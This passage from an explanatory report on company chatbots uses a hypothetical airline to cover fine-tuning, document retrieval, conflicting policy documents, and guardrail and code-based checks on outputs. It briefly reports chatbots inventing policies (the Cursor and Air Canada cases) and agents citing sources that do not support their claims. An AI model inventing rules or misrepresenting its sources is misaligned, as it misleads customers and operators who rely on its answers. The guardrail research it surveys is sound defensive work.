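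OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the document, partly because training can lag behind changes to it and cannot cover every situation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. An operator therefore needs to test the behaviour it relies on, even if the developer has promised it.

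### Fine-tuning on one company's policy

An operator can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the operator's own examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a conversation with a correct answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. In preference training, each example has two answers to the same message, one marked as better. For Calder Air, the better answer might ask for identification before reading out a booking, while the worse one reads it out first and asks afterwards. Supervised examples would show the model only the better answer.

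A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its original behaviour. The total falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds both kinds of dataset for a ranking that runs from platform rules down to tool outputs.

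Liu, Wang and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning on their artificial policies. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples and replaced the policy in the prompt with a short identifier. In a second version, they first trained the models on text generated from the policy, including paraphrases, questions and answers, and simulated cases.

The results depended on how well the model had coped with the prompt. On the most deeply nested policy, the weaker Qwen2.5-32B completed only 1% of tasks with the policy in its prompt. After training on 30,000 examples it completed 52%, or 85% if it had also studied the policy text. The stronger Qwen3-32B did worse after training than with the policy in its prompt, and it lost other abilities:

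| Test of Qwen3-32B | Policy in the prompt | 30,000 examples | Examples and policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Completing tasks when a new rule overrides part of the policy | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Completing tasks under a replacement policy | 53% | 0% | 5% |
| Answering questions about the policy | 76% | 0% | 13% |
| Following general instructions | 44% | 45% | 43% |

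With only 1,000 examples, the same model completed 1% of tasks without the policy text and 16% with it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the drop to zero is large. The model seems to have memorised how to do the tasks without learning to apply rules it was given later.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried τ-bench, with 282 training examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate from 27.0% to 23.5%. Adding the policy text raised it to 28.7% and shortened the input by about a third. These percentages are consistent with 31 successes in 115 tasks before training and 33 after, so the gain may be only two tasks.

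### Prompting or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning saves money mainly by shortening the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that real policy prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes), and their method cut the input by up to 97%. Suppose Calder Air's chatbot gives 500,000 answers a month at €1 per million input tokens. A 50,000-token policy would cost €25,000 a month to send, before any discount for repeated text, while a 2,000-token policy would cost €1,000. But the airline would also have to produce the training examples, and 10,000 examples at ten minutes each would take staff nearly 1,700 hours.

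When Calder Air cuts its refund limit from 30 days to 14, it can edit one line of the prompt, rerun its test set and deploy the new version the same day. If the rule were trained into the model, the airline would need new examples and another round of training and tests. It couldn't rely on a correction in the prompt in the meantime, because the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B handled overriding rules badly. It may also have to repeat the training whenever the developer retires the base model. Fine-tuning is better suited to things that rarely change, such as tone or the order of questions.

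A prompt is also easier to audit. If the log records the prompt's version, a manager can look up which refund rule the chatbot had when it answered a complaint. No one can read a rule from a model's parameters this way, and asking the model doesn't help when it can't answer questions about its own policy.

Another problem is that examples taken from past conversations contain the habits of the people who wrote them. Weller and Barkett point out that past credit decisions may reflect discrimination, so a model that reproduces them faithfully is not necessarily good. If Calder Air's agents used to skip the identity check for spouses, a chatbot trained on their transcripts would probably learn to skip it too.

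## Experiments on answering from company documents

Facts that change, such as Calder Air's refund limit, belong in documents that staff can edit. The chatbot then has to find the right page for each question, and the model has to apply it correctly. Both steps fail fairly often, and they need different fixes.

### Finding the right page

Before customers ask questions, software splits the operator's documents into passages, because answering a question about refunds usually requires only a paragraph on refunds, not the whole contract. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) split PDF files at sentence boundaries into passages of up to 1,000 characters. A badly placed split can put a rule in one passage and its exception in the next.

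The software then builds two indexes. The first records which words each passage contains. The usual scoring method, BM25, ranks a passage higher if it contains the customer's words, especially rare ones, and adjusts for the passage's length. It is good at finding exact terms such as fare codes, but it misses a page that says "refund" when the customer writes "money back".

For the second index, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the customer's question in the same way. The software then ranks passages by cosine similarity,

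cos(q, d) = (q · d)/(‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This search can match "money back" to "refund", but it easily confuses pages on nearly the same subject.

BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion merges the two kinds of search using only each document's position in each list. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, use it in a financial platform's chatbot, which answers from a store of approved questions and replies. A document's score is

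S(d) = Σ w_c/(K + rank_c(d)),

where the sum covers every search c that returned the document and w_c is that search's weight. They set K to 40 and the weights to 1.05 for keywords, 0.85 for the vectors of entry titles and 1.00 for the vectors of entry descriptions.

Suppose the three searches rank Calder Air's pages as follows for the customer who wants money back instead of a voucher:

| Page | Keyword rank | Title rank | Description rank | Score |
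|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights we cancel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.0690 |
| Voucher terms | 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.0633 |
| Flexible fares | Not returned | 1 | 1 | 0.0451 |

The score for "Flights we cancel" is (1.05 + 0.85 + 1.00)/42. The page has the highest combined score although no search ranked it first. With K at 40, first place scores only about 2% more than second, so ranking high on every list matters more than ranking first on one.

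A reranker then reorders the best candidates. The most common kind, a cross-encoder, processes the question and one candidate together and scores how well they match. It can pick up details that a vector may lose, such as whether the airline or the customer cancelled, but it is much slower, so Wu and colleagues use it on only 50 candidates. An ordinary RAG system then puts the top few passages into the prompt, with instructions to answer only from them and cite the one used.

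A search normally returns the closest passages even if none of them answers the question. The operator can set a minimum score for passages, tell the model to abstain when the passages lack the answer, or do both. Testing this requires questions whose answers aren't in the documents. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 of these among its 500 questions about an invented software company with about 500,000 documents.

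### Where one company's chatbot lost the right entry

Wu and colleagues took queries from past conversations, labelled the entry that answers each one, and checked how far that entry got through the system. The table shows the results for 309 queries.

| Stage | Right entry in first place | Right entry still available |
|---|---|---|
| Merged search | 42.1% | 96.8% (top 50) |
| Generic reranker | 56.3% | 95.2% (top 20) |
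| Model's choice from the top 20 | 81.2% | – |

A chatbot that simply sent the top entry after reranking would have been wrong for nearly 44% of the queries. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, corrected many of these errors by reading all 20 candidates. GPT-4o did almost exactly as well, at 81.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that better ranking would help more than a larger model.

The paper's figures only partly support this. The system failed on 18.8% of queries. The search missed the right entry in 3.2% of queries, and the reranker pushed it out of the top 20 in 1.6%. In the other 13.9%, the model received the right entry but chose something else. The swap involved only two models, neither among the strongest available in 2026, so it doesn't show that a better model would make the same mistakes. Some of the errors may also be harmless, because two entries can overlap and only one counted as right.

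Merging the searches clearly helped. In a set of 544 queries, the right entry was in the top 50 for 95.0% with keywords alone, 88.8% with vectors alone and 99.3% with both. (Wu and colleagues chose their settings partly on these queries, so the last figure may be slightly flattering.)

Reranking is less dependable. The generic reranker raised first-place accuracy from 41% to 59% on the same queries, but a similar one made results worse in tests by Zahweh and colleagues. It reduced the share of questions with the answer passage in the top five from 89% to 77%, and the share of correct answers from 63% to 54%. A language model that ranked the whole list put the right passage in the top five for 96% of questions, although the two rerankers had tied on a standard web-search test. Shi and colleagues also found that rerankers either made no significant difference or lowered scores on their simulated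 bank's tasks. An operator therefore has to test a reranker on its own documents.

### What the training gains amount to

Wu and colleagues next trained the reranker on 492 of the company's queries, each paired with the right entry and seven wrong ones from the search results. The training also pushed the reranker's scores towards a teacher model's, which helps a reranker keep its general ability.

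On 37 queries held back from training, the reranker's first-place accuracy rose from 56.8% (21 queries) to 75.7% (28 queries). Wu and colleagues don't report how many queries the old reranker got right and the new one got wrong. If there were none, two equally good rerankers would produce a gap at least this large less than 2% of the time. If the new reranker gained nine queries and lost two, they would do so more than 6% of the time. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, since 28 out of 37 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 60% to 87%.

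A larger test is more convincing. On 409 turns from 200 new conversations, first-place accuracy rose from 69.4% to 79.2%, or about 40 more turns. Reviewers also judged the whole conversations, and a conversation passed only if every turn was right:

| System | Conversations that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reranker, original model | 173 of 200 | 86.5% |
| Trained reranker, original model | 177 of 200 | 88.5% |
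| Generic reranker, trained model | 181 of 200 | 90.5% |
| Trained reranker, trained model | 185 of 200 | 92.5% |

The trained model had learned by direct preference optimisation from 117 pairs, each with a better and a worse decision. In 53 pairs, the better decision was to ask a question instead of giving the wrong entry. In 38, it was to choose a different entry, and in 26, it was to give an entry instead of asking an unnecessary question.

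The reranker's gain of four conversations could easily be chance. Even if four conversations improved and none got worse, two equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The model's gain of eight is stronger evidence, but its strength also depends on how many conversations got worse. Wu and colleagues claim no statistical significance for any of these differences. The sample is large enough to give a rough level, since 173 out of 200 is consistent with a true rate of 81–91%, but it can't show whether training the reranker or the model is more worthwhile.

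With the trained model and generic reranker, 20 of 632 turns (3.2%) were wrong. Only one conversation had two wrong turns, so the errors were spread across 19 conversations, and 9.5% of conversations failed.

These results all come from one company, and the researchers machine-translated customers' messages into English before testing. The choice might be harder or easier at another company, depending on how much its entries overlap.

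### Choosing an approved answer

In this system, the model returns either the number of an approved entry or a decision to ask the customer for more information or to hand off. If it returns a number, software looks up that entry's reply, so the model doesn't compose the main answer. The operator can let a model wrap the reply in a summary, but that brings back some of the risk of invented details.

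Ordinary code controls which account data the system may read and limits how many clarifying questions the chatbot can ask. It also determines whether a handoff is due, based on the state of the conversation rather than a single keyword. When a question depends on the customer's account, the code checks the permitted data against the company's rules and adds any match to the top of the candidate list. The model still chooses from the list, because Wu and colleagues think systems that answer directly from matched rules act too readily on unreliable data.

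If Calder Air used this design, the customer who wanted a refund would receive a paragraph that the airline's staff had written and checked. As with older template chatbots, the operator would know what its chatbot could say about refunds, while the language model would handle customers' varied wording. Cursor's bot could not have invented a login rule if it had been limited to approved replies.

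The design can still give a true answer to a different question. In the tests, one customer moved an asset between accounts and then couldn't find it. The original model chose an entry that was too specific, while the trained model asked for details. Another customer wrote "Unfreeze my withdrawal" and got a generic clarifying question, although an entry on withdrawal restrictions was available.

Free-form answers are better suited than approved replies to requests that need parts of several documents. For example, a single approved reply may not cover a customer who asks about both his own refund and his wife's. A free-form answer can also apply a rule to the customer's dates. With approved replies, staff would have to write one for each such case or let the chatbot hand it off.

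Wu and colleagues used selection in all their controlled tests, so the tests don't compare it with free-form answers. Their post-launch comparison with an older retrieval system, discussed alongside the audits of live chatbots, changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection either. A mixed design seems sensible for Calder Air, with approved replies for refunds, where a wrong answer costs €800, and free-form answers for questions where a mistake costs little, such as what to pack.

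### Outdated and contradictory documents

Calder Air's old refund page may still be in the store beside the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that two versions of a policy that differ only in the number of days are almost equally similar to the question, so the search may return either or both. *ConflictRAG* (2026) notes that when it returns both, a conventional system passes them to the model without flagging the contradiction.

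Zahweh and colleagues measured the effect with 100 documents and an altered version of each, in which two passages were changed so that each gave a different answer to a question than the original did. The table shows the results without a reranker for the 200 affected questions.

| Document store | Altered passage reached the model | Correct answers | Answers with the altered fact |
|---|---|---|---|
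| Original documents only | 0% | 66.5% | 0% |
| Altered versions added | 85.0% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Altered versions added, with a check at upload | 18.0% | 63.5% | 0.5% |

The model, GPT-4o mini, rarely repeated the altered fact and more often declined to answer. In the version with a cross-encoder, abstentions rose from 32.0% to 42.5% and correct answers fell from 62.5% to 51.0%.

The 3.5% figure offers operators little reassurance. The altered passages named a different person, place or other item of the same type, and many of these substitutes were probably implausible. Earlier research cited by Zahweh and colleagues found that small changes to numbers mislead models far more reliably than implausible claims do. If a company document gave the wrong refund limit, such as 30 days, the error would look plausible.

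When a file is uploaded, software finds up to 30 similar passages from other files for each new passage. A language model compares each pair that is similar enough and looks for conflicting claims about the same thing in the same period. If it finds a conflict, the system holds the new passage back until a person keeps the old text, the new text, or both with a tag, or writes a replacement.

The check caught 79% of the conflicts it examined, and 95% of the conflicts it flagged were real. But the ones it missed were typically pairs of passages that were identical except for one name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. Editing a refund limit would create such a pair, so Calder Air should also use ordinary software to list every changed number when someone uploads a new version.

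Contradictions in differently worded text were harder to find. On real examples from Wikipedia, the similarity filter and the model together would have caught about 60% of them. The experiment assumed that the person reviewing each conflict always chose correctly. Even with that assumption, the improvement in correct answers was too small to rule out chance.

Another approach is to record which version of a document is in force and search only that one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a system that does this, VersionRAG, which answered 90% of questions correctly on a test about documents that change, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

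### Terms that apply to someone else

Two current pages can give different answers because they apply to different customers. Calder Air's flexible fares may allow a refund at any time, while its basic fares allow none. A customer who asks "Can I get a refund?" rarely mentions the type of fare.

Company documents are especially prone to this problem because many of them resemble one another. Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours. It was 0.83 both for their invented company's documents and for a sample of real documents from their employer, Onyx, but 0.69 for a collection of web pages. Thirty of their questions include details that single out one correct document among several relevant ones. For each of these questions, they list false statements that a chatbot would probably make if it used the wrong document, so that a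 grader can recognise the mistake.

Better searching can't help if the question leaves out a detail the answer depends on, such as the fare type. Calder Air's system should take the fare type from the customer's booking and remove the other fares' pages before searching. If there is no booking, the chatbot should ask the customer which fare they mean. For business customers with their own negotiated contracts, the code must also exclude every other customer's contract, since an answer from someone else's contract would be false and would breach confidence.

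### The right document, misread

Models also make mistakes with the right document in the prompt. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, included a test in which a model writes a long answer from a supplied document and automatic graders check whether the answer is grounded in it. These are some of the scores from December 2025, with two of the leaderboard's other tests for comparison:

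| Model | Answering from a supplied document | Recalling facts from memory | Answering with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor on knowledge and search, but about five points lower on staying within a supplied document. On the same measure, GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. Developers have since replaced these models, and their successors may score quite differently. Because a newer model can be worse at grounding, an operator should retest it before accepting an upgrade. The failure rates are probably higher than they would be in customer service, where answers are shorter and offer fewer chances to add an unsupported claim.

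Shi and colleagues built a simulated bank in which the agent has to apply documents as well as repeat them. Across the six model settings tested, agents completed an average of 32% of tasks when they received exactly the right documents, 17–19% when they had to search, and about 2% with no documents. When agents received all the bank's documents at once, even the best result was only about 12%.

In one task, agents must find the savings account with the highest interest rate. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take a particular credit card, but another account pays more without the card. Many agents recommended the account with the bonus rate. Each document was accurate, but these agents erred by not comparing them.

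The type of search mattered little in this test. Average scores were 17.0% with keyword search, and 16.9% and 17.1% with two embedding models. Letting the agent explore the files with text commands raised the average to 19.2%, but the agents took longer to reply. The model's choice of search terms made more difference. With the same embedding index, Claude 4.5 Opus found 57% of the documents it needed, whereas GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning found 28%.

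The best recent score from Artificial Analysis is higher than any of these earlier models achieved, even when they were given the right documents in the prompt. If the test conditions were similar, models have become better at applying documents, not just at finding them.

### Citations that don't support the answer

A link to the source lets a customer check an answer, but only if the source supports it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. For example, Calder Air's chatbot might give the right 14-day limit but link to the page on flexible fares. A customer who follows the link would think the answer was wrong or the limit didn't apply.

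*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) checked citations in reports that AI agents wrote from web searches. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 81% led to a page on the right subject. But the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

When models could search more, the sources they cited supported fewer of their claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A company chatbot that answers from a few passages is closer to the 2-call limit. The scoring was also strict. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, every uncited sentence before it counted as a claim about that source, even if the model meant the citation for the last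 sentence only.

These results still show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the answer is right. An operator can add a tool that detects unsupported claims, and a later section covers the accuracy of such tools. Approved replies avoid most of the problem because software can attach the source of the chosen reply, so the model cannot cite a different one.

### Keeping the documents up to date

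When an answer is wrong, the log can show which part of the system to repair. Wu and colleagues sort failures by the last stage at which the right entry was still available:

| What the log shows | Repair |
|---|---|
| No entry answers the question | Write one |
| An entry exists but the search missed it | Reword the entry or change how the system rewrites questions for searching |
| The search found it but the reranker placed it too low | Add the query to the reranker's training examples |
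| The model saw it and chose something else | Add a pair of better and worse decisions to the model's training, or edit the prompt |
| A rule about the customer's account misled the model | Correct the rule's conditions |

The company collects much of this information during handoffs. The employee who takes over sees the conversation, the chatbot's attempted answer and the entries the search found, and marks the entry that would have solved the problem. If none would have, the case goes to the people who maintain the entries. Nothing changes automatically, and the team tests each proposed change by replaying past conversations before it goes live.

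Small prompt edits can help too. Wu and colleagues kept the search results fixed for 200 development conversations and revised the prompt in three rounds. The share of conversations with no errors rose from 79.0% to 83.5%. Nearly all the gain came from the first round, which dealt with matching questions directly to entries. They chose the edits by studying failures in the same conversations, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.

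This process would probably miss an outdated entry, because reviewers judged answers against the approved entries. If Calder Air's entry still gave the old 30-day limit, a chatbot that repeated it would pass, and an employee who didn't know about the change might mark it correct. The airline therefore needs a named owner for each page and a rule that no policy change takes effect until the owner has replaced the page, removed old copies and rerun the test questions on that subject.

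## Experiments on checks placed around the model

Even with current documents and a well-tested prompt, a chatbot will write some bad drafts. Operators try to stop them with checks on the customer's message, on the draft answer, or on an action such as a refund just before it happens. These checks decide in quite different ways:

| Check | How it decides | Usual place | What it could stop at Calder Air |
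|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-category filter | A model sorts text into harms it learned in training | Before and after the chatbot's model | Threats or sexual content |
| Guardrail model with run-time rules | A model reads the operator's rules together with the text | Before and after the chatbot's model | A comparison with a rival's fares |
| Deterministic check | Ordinary code compares exact values | Before an action | A refund claimed after the deadline |

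Where a check runs matters as much as how it works. If a man asks about his own refund and his wife's, his message is harmless, and the company has to check the draft reply to find out whether the chatbot has disclosed her details. A check on the customer's message can run while the model is writing, so it need not delay the reply, but a check on the draft adds its full running time because the customer can't see the reply until it passes.

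### Filters with fixed categories

Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a language model trained to recognise harms such as violence and self-harm. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested it on DynaBench, their set of 543 conversations in which a chatbot either follows or breaks a company's rules. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged conversations that break a rule. Llama Guard 3 scored 84.2% on a standard test of harmful content but only 13.1% on DynaBench.

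The test gave Llama Guard 3 an extra category called "Policy Violations", which its developers hadn't trained it to detect. The low score therefore means it is the wrong tool for enforcing a rule such as "Do not give discounts", not that it is a bad filter for threats or self-harm.

### Guardrail models that read the operator's rules

DynaGuard receives the rules and the conversation together, so an operator can change a rule without retraining the model. To build the training set, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Other models wrote conversations for these policies. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models judge best that way. DynaGuard learned to give one verdict on the whole policy. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample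 of 743.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.1% on DynaBench, compared with 60.7% for the general model it started from and 70.1% for GPT-4o mini. It scored almost as well (72.5%) when it gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning first.

Hoover and colleagues cite the Air Canada case as an example of a harm that fixed categories miss. But a guardrail with run-time rules would have caught the chatbot's answer only if those rules included the airline's terms for bereavement fares. A general rule against promising refunds that the airline doesn't offer would not have been enough, because it doesn't specify which refunds the airline offers.

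### Reasoning only on hard cases

AdaGuard, from the bank Capital One, gives a separate verdict on each rule, so a company can log which rule stopped a message. It has three modes (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, *ADAGUARD*, 2026). It can give verdicts alone, write out its reasoning on every rule, or rate how hard each rule is to apply to the message and reason only about the hard ones. If a customer asks Calder Air, "Would I have been better off flying with someone else?", the third mode could skip reasoning about the rule on identity checks but might include it for the rule against comparing competitors.

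Training starts with worked examples in all three formats. A panel of three models supplies the difficulty labels, according to how often their verdicts agree. Reinforcement learning then rewards a readable format, correct verdicts, and sensible choices about when to reason. When the model chooses to reason about a rule, the software also runs it on the same rule without reasoning and compares the results:

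| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 for a hard rule, +0.8 for an easy one |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

Another model rates the quality of the reasoning and adjusts these rewards, and a separate penalty discourages skipping the reasoning on a hard rule. Without the comparison, the model soon reasoned about nearly every rule. With the comparison and the quality rating, it was just as accurate but reasoned about only 37% of them.

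Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared AdaGuard with other guardrails on policies from 20 categories they had kept out of its training. Gemma 4 26B is a general Google model not trained specifically as a guardrail, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an OpenAI guardrail model with adjustable reasoning effort.

| Guardrail | F1 on unseen policies | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7% | 0.8 s |
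| DynaGuard 8B, verdict only | 79.6% | 2.3 s |
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 79.4% | 6.7 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, low effort | 86.7% | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium effort | 86.6% | 22.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, high effort | 77.7% | 63.0 s |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.8% | 3.9 s |
| AdaGuard, verdicts only | 86.6% | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every rule | 88.2% | 11.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard rules | 88.2% | 7.5 s |

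The general model had the highest score and was faster than both of AdaGuard's reasoning modes. AdaGuard's main advantage is that it is smaller and needs much less memory. An operator that already runs a good general model may not need a specialised guardrail.

These scores probably overstate how well the guardrails would enforce a company's rules. The policies come from public safety datasets, which would explain why Llama Guard 3 scored 73.7% here and 13.1% on DynaBench. The test also covers only users' messages, not the chatbot's draft answers. A guardrail gets credit for flagging a bad message even if it identifies the wrong rule. AdaGuard's F1 was about 80% when scored rule by rule.

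### When more reasoning makes a check worse

Raising gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning effort from low to high made it nearly eight times slower and lowered its score by nine points. DynaGuard gained nothing from reasoning on the same test. Even when reasoning helps, the net gain may be small. Near the end of AdaGuard's training, reasoning corrected 23% of the verdicts for which the model used it but changed another 17% from right to wrong, so most of the corrections only offset new mistakes.

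The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces*, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) generated chains of reasoning that imitate how an expert checks a case against specific provisions. Models given these traces in training or in the prompt judged compliance with HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and the EU's GDPR more accurately and became better at citing the right clause. An operator could try the same with its own rules by adding a few worked decisions to the guardrail's prompt and testing whether the verdicts improve.

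### Long rule lists and changed rules

A guardrail can reach the right verdict without using the rules properly. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) shuffled the rules in each policy, which doesn't change what the policy allows, yet the accuracy of the guardrail DynaGuard fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. They also took examples that broke a rule and deleted that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard switched to "safe" in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for the small general model Qwen3-4B and 82% for its reasoning version.

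If Calder Air dropped its ban on fare comparisons, the guardrail might keep blocking them because they resemble the violations it was trained on. An operator that removes a rule should therefore test the newly permitted answers.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, deals with this by training on the same content under different rules. A message that breaks one policy may be labelled acceptable under another that adds an exemption. On tests with changing rules, its slow mode was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

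Li and colleagues also wanted the benefit of reasoning without the delay. Their guardrail, LPG, feeds its internal state back into itself for ten steps instead of writing out its reasoning, then outputs a short verdict with the number of the broken rule. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

LPG's average accuracy was 84.5% across two tests with very different results. It scored 96.9% on a dataset whose training portion it had learned from. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, barely ahead of DynaGuard's 71.8%. DynaBench policies have about 14 rules on average and as many as 91. Hidden reasoning helped somewhat on these policies, since a version of LPG without it scored 68.1%. A version that wrote out all its reasoning scored about 73%.

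### A small model for one rule

An operator can train a small model on one important rule instead of giving a guardrail a long list of rules. Operators rarely have enough labelled violations for this, so *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) used only synthetic examples. A language model lists the ways in which cases can vary, then writes examples close to the boundary of the rule, each with an intended label. Another model argues for that label to two model judges. If both judges agree with the label within two rounds, the example goes into the training set. Otherwise, the first model revises the example using their objections.

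One of their rules requires a set reply when a customer sends the same message three times. The generator wrote a conversation in which a gambler asks whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, whether it lowers the payout, and whether removing bets lowers it. The judges disagreed over whether these questions counted as the same message, so the generator replaced one with a clearly different question.

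Each trained model learned from 1,000 such examples. The table shows accuracy on human-labelled tests of 112 to 200 cases per task.

| Model | Repeated messages | Employees' locations | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, before training | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
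| GPT-4.1 nano, after training | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |

Training clearly improved GPT-4.1 nano, but the trained model's lead over GPT-5 mini is small on three of the four tasks. On repeated messages, the lead is about three conversations out of 158. The debate was worth the effort, since accuracy in a separate comparison was 85% with it, 58% with unchecked examples, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples.

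Like fine-tuning the chatbot itself, this approach suits rules that rarely change, such as keeping employees' locations private.

### Checks in ordinary code

Some rules don't need a model to judge them. Suppose a customer asks Calder Air's chatbot to refund €180 for a flight that the airline cancelled ten days ago. The model works out what the customer wants and passes the booking number to the refund software, which then runs these checks:

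1. Has the customer passed the identity check for this booking? If not, the software asks for it and stops.
2. Does the booking record show that the airline cancelled the flight, and did it do so no more than 14 days ago? If not, the software refuses the refund and gives the reason.
3. How much did the customer pay, less any earlier refund? If the result is above €200, the software sends the case to an agent.

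The software makes the payment only after completing all three checks. It takes the dates and amounts from the airline's records, so neither the customer nor the model can supply false ones. A customer who insists that an agent promised 30 days may persuade a language model but can't affect the date comparison. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time.

The checks must also run before the chatbot makes any promise. Otherwise the model could write "You'll get €180 back" without calling the refund software. Calder Air could let only the software write the sentence stating the decision and the amount, and block any draft that contains a sum of money from another source. The airline would still have to update the code whenever the refund limit changes.

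Checking single actions doesn't ensure that the agent follows the whole procedure. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested this on τ²-Bench's telecoms tasks. A run passed only if the agent reached the right outcome and completed every required step, such as diagnosing the fault before changing anything and getting the customer's consent. A system that guided the agent through the whole workflow passed 56.2% of 160 runs. An ordinary agent passed 17.5%, and PolicyGuard, which checks individual actions, passed 13.1%.

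A check can also combine code with narrow questions to a model. For example, a policy may require the chatbot to offer a human agent once a customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A program can't easily recognise a rephrased complaint, and a language model may miscount. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a written policy into a program that uses a small model to judge matters such as whether a message repeats an earlier one, and code to do the counting. A stronger model writes the program, invents cases in which the program might depart from the policy, and revises it.

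GPT-5.4 nano was right 56% of the time on a rule of this kind with the policy in its prompt, and 82% with the program. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort reached 89% without a program. The programs also gave more consistent results. When two cheaper models ran one five times, the result changed at least once in 5–7% of cases, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5 without one. That test involved identifying which items on a screen a user meant, so the difference could be smaller for company rules. The program can also be consistently wrong, since it learns from the stronger model's reading of the policy.

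### Translating a policy into logic

A more ambitious approach translates the policy into formal logic and proves that an answer follows from it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a commercial version from Amazon Web Services called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first translates the policy into a set of rules, M, which staff can inspect and correct. For each draft answer, three models separately translate the facts it assumes, P, and its conclusion, C. If the translations agree, a program called a solver determines whether

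M ∧ P ⊨ C,

meaning that the conclusion must be true whenever the rules and the assumed facts are.

Suppose Calder Air allows a refund if and only if it cancelled the flight no more than 14 days ago. The chatbot drafts the answer, "We cancelled your flight, so you can have a refund." This doesn't follow, because the draft leaves out the cancellation date. The solver returns one case in which the conclusion is true (say, a flight cancelled 10 days ago) and one in which it is false (20 days ago). The chatbot can use these cases to add the deadline to its answer.

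An and colleagues ran the system three times on 563 answers about written policies and report "soundness" above 99%. Here are the counts:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

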